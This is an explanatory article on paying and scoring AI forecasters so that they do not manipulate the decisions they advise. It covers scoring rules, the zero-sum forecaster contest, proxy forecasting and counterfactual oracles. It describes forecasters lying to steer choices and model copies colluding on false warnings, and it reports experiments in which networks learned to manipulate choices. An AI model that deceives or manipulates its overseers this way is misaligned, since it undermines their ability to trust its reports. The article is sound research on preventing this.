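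Someone who maximises an average, such as expected profit, meets the condition, because linear functions are convex. The lexicographic preferences described earlier don't meet it, because they rule out even the smallest increase in the chance of catastrophe in return for ordinary success. A convex function can't express this because it has no jumps away from the edges of its domain, so a small enough change in the chance of catastrophe changes its value by less than some ordinary gain does. A very large penalty for catastrophe comes close to expressing these preferences, but only if the expert could pay it.

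A recommendation does not tell the decision-maker what to expect from the action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay an expert by score when the decision-maker always follows the expert's recommendation. They use the term "decision scoring rule" only for this case, which is narrower than usual. They prove that, apart from a few extreme cases, such a score can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about only one feature of the recommended action's outcome, its expected utility.

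To see why, suppose actions X and Y have the same expected utility, but the expert expects to earn more by recommending X because its outcome is easier to predict. If Y becomes very slightly better, the decision-maker prefers Y, but the expert still expects to earn more by recommending X. To prevent this, the payment must have the same expected value for all actions with the same expected utility, so it can't reward honesty about anything other than expected utility.

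Adding a reward for accuracy can lead a forecaster to recommend a bad action over the best one. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. If the best action has ten possible outcomes, an accurate forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.1 for that action and 1 for the bad one.

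This restriction limits what a decision-maker can learn about risk. An action worth £50,000 on average might pay £50,000 every time, or it might usually pay more but have a small chance of causing ruin. The expert earns the same in either case, so has no strict incentive to reveal which it is. Chen and colleagues show that a payment can also elicit the full forecast if the decision-maker's preferences fit a strictly convex function. This condition is easy to meet with two outcomes, because the expected utility determines the probability of success. With three or more, the decision-maker would have to dislike every blend of two equally good prospects, which someone who maximises an average does not.

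Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every score of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. For example, each share might pay £1 if the action succeeds, with the first share costing a penny and each further share costing a penny more than the last. If the expert recommends A, they value a share at 50p, so they buy about 50 and expect a profit of about £12. If they recommended B, they would buy about 25 and expect about £3. The expert therefore recommends A, and the number of shares they buy reveals A's chance of success. The prices must be the same whichever action the expert recommends.

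### Judging the outcome

A decision-maker who pays in shares has to value the outcome. The energy company can read its profit from its accounts, but most decisions produce no such figure. The decision-maker can at least wait and value only the outcome that occurred. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a funder who asks an AI system which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. The funder pays for the recommended project and another picked at random, then rewards the system according to how much better the recommended one turned out. The funder's assessment can be entirely subjective.

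Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the expert's payment must be a linear function of utility, so the expert has to share in losses as well as gains. Suppose a company gives an expert 1% of any profit but charges it nothing for a loss. Recommending an action with a certain profit of £100,000 earns the expert £1,000. Recommending a gamble with equal chances of a £300,000 profit and a £1 million loss earns it £1,500 on average, although the company expects to lose £350,000. A catastrophe is an extreme case of this problem, because the expert could never pay its share of the loss and there may be nobody left to collect it.

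Hudson adds that an outcome can change what the decision-maker wants or its ability to report those wants. For example, an AI system rewarded for people's stated satisfaction might score highest by recommending an action that leaves them too afraid to complain.

Shares also make it harder to use several experts. None of them may sell shares they don't own, because an expert who would profit from failure has a reason to give bad advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that the decision-maker can't generally pay experts in proportion to how much they change its mind, as a prediction market does. Even an expert whose information turns out to be worthless must expect to earn something.

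### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's zero-sum contest produces a full forecast for the best action, without a lottery and without anyone putting a value on the outcome. Two forecasters each report a conditional forecast for every action. If the decision-maker takes action a and outcome i occurs, the first forecaster receives

S(p₁(a), i) − S(p₂(a), i)

where S is a symmetric, strictly proper score. The second receives the same amount with the opposite sign. With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others'. For each action, the decision-maker believes whichever forecast is more favourable, then takes the action that looks best.

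The table applies the contest to the A/B example with the log score. The second forecaster is honest except in the third row.

| First forecaster's report | Second forecaster's report | Action taken | First forecaster's expected score | Second forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 25% (true) | A 50%, B 25% (true) | A | 0 | 0 |
| A 20%, B 25% | A 50%, B 25% (true) | A | −0.223 | 0.223 |
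| A 20%, B 25% | A 20%, B 25% | B | 0 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 51% | A 50%, B 25% (true) | B | −0.141 | 0.141 |

A lone forecaster benefited from falsely reporting 20% for A, but the same report now loses an expected 0.223 against an honest rival. If both forecasters report 20%, the decision-maker takes B and each has an expected score of zero. Either one could then gain 0.223 by reporting A's true probability of 50%, because the decision-maker would believe that forecast and take A. B's outcome is still easier to predict, but that raises both forecasters' accuracy equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

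The general proof concerns an *equilibrium*, a set of reports in which neither forecaster could gain by changing only its own report. It assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

1. In equilibrium, each forecaster expects exactly zero. One that expected less could copy its rival's report and get zero whatever happened. Since the two scores always add up to zero, neither can expect more than zero either.
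2. No action looks better than the best action really is. If one did, the decision-maker would take some action because of an exaggerated forecast. The forecaster that exaggerated less, or either of them if they exaggerated equally, could report the truth about that action without changing the choice, because the decision-maker would still believe the other's exaggeration. The honest forecaster would then expect more than zero, which contradicts step 1.
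3. Neither forecaster makes the best action look worse than it is. If one did, its rival could report the truth about it. By step 2, nothing else would look better, so the decision-maker would take the best action and the honest forecaster would again expect more than zero.
4. The decision-maker therefore takes the best action. Each forecaster faces a strictly proper score for it and can't change its rival's forecast, so both report honestly about it.

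The proof guarantees honesty only about the action taken. A forecaster gains nothing by lying about the other actions, and a large lie is risky. In the A/B example under the log score, if a forecaster gives B less than about an 8% chance, its rival can claim that B has just over a 50% chance. The decision-maker would then take B, and the rival's forecast, though false, would have the higher expected score.

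Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric score can achieve this for every set of preferences, so developers can't expect the right incentives to arise by accident.

### What the contest offers when some actions are dangerous

A lone forecaster can veto an action by calling it catastrophic, but one of two competing forecasters can't do so by itself, because the other can report the truth and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast. The decision-maker can therefore use the forecasts to decide which actions to ban. Hudson proves, under mild conditions on the lottery, that a decision-maker that wants to randomise only over acceptable actions ends up with the same lottery it would have chosen if it had known the truth. It learns which actions are unacceptable, though not necessarily how bad they would be.

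The proof requires only that the decision-maker can rank any two forecasts consistently. It therefore covers someone who puts avoiding catastrophe before everything else, even though no share can represent that person's preferences.

The diner can also use the contest to shorten the list of 300 dishes, by splitting it in half, asking for a forecast about each half, keeping the better half and repeating. Nine rounds are enough. Neither forecaster gains an advantage over the other by using later advice to steer the diner towards a predictable meal, because that would help both equally. In a faster method from Hudson, the diner asks a forecaster which dish the diner will end up choosing, then holds a single contest between that dish and all the others.

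### Testing the contest on small networks

Hudson tested the contest on simulated decisions with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose an action by a softmax lottery. Hudson trained the forecasting networks on the log score and deliberately let them improve it by influencing the choice as well as by being accurate.

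Some forecasters trained without a contest, while others competed against an exact copy of themselves or a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the network. Without a contest, forecasts became the most accurate for the actions taken, but accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results also levelled off earlier and lower. Under both forms of the contest, accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Each form's differences from training without a contest were statistically significant.

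In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competing against a slightly different version reduced the manipulation faster and further than training that removed the reward for influence, a statistically significant difference. Competing against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the reward.

The experiments support the scoring rule more than the complete mechanism. The softmax lottery gave every action some chance of being chosen, so Hudson did not test a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking action. The results still held in a check that limited the lottery to actions of above-median value. The competitors were also versions of the same network, so the experiments provide little evidence about forecasters with very different knowledge.

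### When the forecasters disagree

A forecaster that knows more than its rival has a reason to steer the decision-maker towards the actions its rival is most wrong about. Suppose A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 25% chance. The first forecaster knows both chances, while the second is right about A but believes that B has only a 1% chance. If the first is honest, the decision-maker takes A and both forecasters expect a score of zero. If the first instead claims that B has just over a 50% chance, the decision-maker takes B, which halves its chance of success. The first forecaster expects to gain 0.466, because its claim, though badly wrong, has a better expected score than the rival's 1%.

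This effect may be useful when the differences are small. Hudson suggests that the slightly different versions unlearned manipulation faster because the more accurate one had an incentive to get the action taken. Training two similar forecasters together may keep the differences small, but nobody has established how small they need to be. Very similar forecasters may also coordinate. Two copies of a model that shared some other goal could both predict that A would be catastrophic, and each would still have an expected score of zero.

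A further difficulty is that the decision-maker has to commit to believing the more favourable forecast. In equilibrium this does no harm, because the forecasters agree about the best action. But suppose one forecaster says that C is the best option and the other says that it will destroy the factory. Under the rule, the decision-maker must take C, but a sensible one would refuse. If forecasters know that one warning is enough, each of them has a veto again. A false warning about A would lead the decision-maker to take B, and if both forecasters are honest about B, both expect zero from the contest. The liar neither gains nor loses, so even a slight outside interest in B would be enough to motivate the lie.

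Hudson shows that with two forecasters, the decision-maker can average the forecasts instead, provided its preferences satisfy the independence axiom. This uses both reports, but it can fail with more forecasters. Suppose ten forecasters all falsely report A at 5% and report B at its true 25%. If one changed its report to 100% for A and zero for B, the averages would be 14.5% and 22.5%, so the decision-maker would still take B. No forecaster can get A tested by changing only its own report, so none can gain by telling the truth about A.

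### Separating the recommendation from the forecast

Oesterheld has questioned whether the contest achieves anything that two forecasters with separate jobs could not. In his alternative, the first forecaster recommends an action and receives a share of the resulting utility. The second forecasts the outcome of that action and receives an ordinary accuracy score. In the A/B example, the first recommends A, and the second reports 50% because it has no influence over the choice. The decision-maker gets the best action and an honest forecast for it, even if the two forecasters' beliefs differ. But the second must give its forecast only after the first has made its recommendation, or it would have a reason to mislead the first.

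Supporters of the contest replied that it doesn't require the decision-maker to specify a utility function, and that if people could specify exactly what they wanted, they could simply train an AI system to pursue it. Oesterheld answered that the decision-maker doesn't need to specify one in advance, because it can judge the single outcome that occurs. In the contest, it has to compare whole distributions over possible futures, which is harder and may give forecasters more chances to deceive it.

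Supporters of the contest argued that a bad consequence is less likely to be missed when people see the full forecast before choosing than when a fixed formula is used. Oesterheld replied that this doesn't favour the contest, because a decision-maker can also see a lone forecaster's full forecasts before choosing, and then pay the forecaster according to the outcome.

He accepts that the contest works for a wider range of preferences than his alternative, which requires a decision-maker who maximises expected utility. But he thinks other kinds of preference are too implausible for this to matter much. For a company that cares about profit, he is probably right, and separate jobs are safer because they still work when the forecasters' beliefs differ. The wider range matters more to someone who refuses to accept any chance of catastrophe in exchange for ordinary gains.

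### Forecasting a proxy

In Wang and Pfeiffer's 2023 design, the decision-maker scores forecasts against something it will see whichever action it takes. Suppose the company choosing between two product lines has run a private customer test of one of them. It asks experts to forecast the test result for each line, and scores the forecasts for the line it tested. It then combines the forecasts with its own result and makes the line that looks better. The experts' pay doesn't depend on which line the company makes, so they have no reason to influence the choice.

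In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, evidence about a product is favourable two thirds of the time if the product would succeed and one third of the time if it would fail. Suppose a product starts with even odds of success, and an expert then gets one favourable piece of evidence. The expert should believe that the product has a 2/3 chance of success and that the company's test has a 5/9 chance of being favourable. The company can calculate the chance of success by tripling the expert's forecast of the test result and subtracting one, which gives 2/3. This also triples any error, so a forecast that is 5 percentage points too high makes success look 15 points more likely than it is.

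The company must be able to verify the proxy, and must know or learn how closely it is related to success. The proxy's errors must also be independent of the experts' errors. If the customer test and the experts rely on the same flawed survey, the experts earn high scores by repeating its mistakes. The company should also keep secret which line it tested, because otherwise the experts would have no reason to forecast the other one carefully.

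A company with no evidence of its own can get some from an adviser, who receives a share of the profit for revealing it. It can also ask two people for their evidence and reward them for agreeing. To stop them from always giving the same answer, the company compares their answers over several similar tasks and penalises agreement that doesn't depend on the evidence. In either case, the people who supply the proxy must not collude with the experts who forecast it.

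In a simulation with two actions and three learning agents, the forecasts stabilised after about five million rounds. The company's choices were then as good as those of a statistical model that had all the evidence. The simulated company still drew its actions at random to learn, although Wang and Pfeiffer point out that it could stop once it knew how to interpret the forecasts. They have not tested the design on people.

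If an action must never be taken, a forecast about it can't be checked directly, but a forecast about a proxy can. For example, engineers could forecast the results of testing a scale model of a dangerous reactor that their company will not build. But because their pay depends only on the test, they have no financial reason to say so if the full-size reactor could fail in a way that the model can't.

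### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle*, nobody sees the AI system's forecast on a few randomly chosen occasions. An automated system records each hidden forecast and scores it once the outcome is known. On all other occasions, people read the forecast and the AI system gets no reward. The AI system therefore can't gain by influencing its readers, and does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast.

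*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as two parallel worlds, one in which people read the forecast and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the world without readers, so the system has no incentive to affect the other. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides the answers only in the world model the system plans with, so its users can read every answer.

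Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true once people read it. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its predictions, but not when people did. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because whoever asks will read it, so the answer describes a world they are not in.

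The design has a more basic limitation for choosing between actions, because it predicts what will happen if the decision-maker ignores the forecast but not what other actions would lead to. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that to find out whether a medical treatment works, people must test it when the oracle's answer is hidden. The scheme then resembles Hanson's dice and still can't test an action that nobody may take. The decision-maker can still learn how dangerous carrying on as usual would be, as long as nobody puts the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. Otherwise, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second's answer.

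### Comparing the options

| Option | What the decision-maker learns | Does it risk bad actions? | What it must specify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery after a prior ban | Honest forecasts for every action on the list | Yes, but only those on the list | Which actions are acceptable | It learns nothing about banned actions and may overlook a danger |
| Recommendation paid in shares | The best action and its expected utility | No | The value of the outcome that occurs | An acceptable average can hide a small chance of disaster |
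| Zero-sum contest | The best action and a full forecast for it | No, if the forecasters have the same beliefs | A ranking of forecasts | A better-informed forecaster can gain by lying |
| Separate recommendation and forecast | The best action and a full forecast for it | No | The value of the outcome that occurs | The first forecaster may favour outcomes that only look good |
| Proxy forecasting | Forecasts of a proxy for each action | No | How the proxy relates to success | The proxy may miss the danger that matters |
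| Counterfactual oracle | What happens if nobody reads the forecast | Only if it tests them when the answer is hidden | A reliable automatic way to score answers | It can't assess an action that nobody tests |
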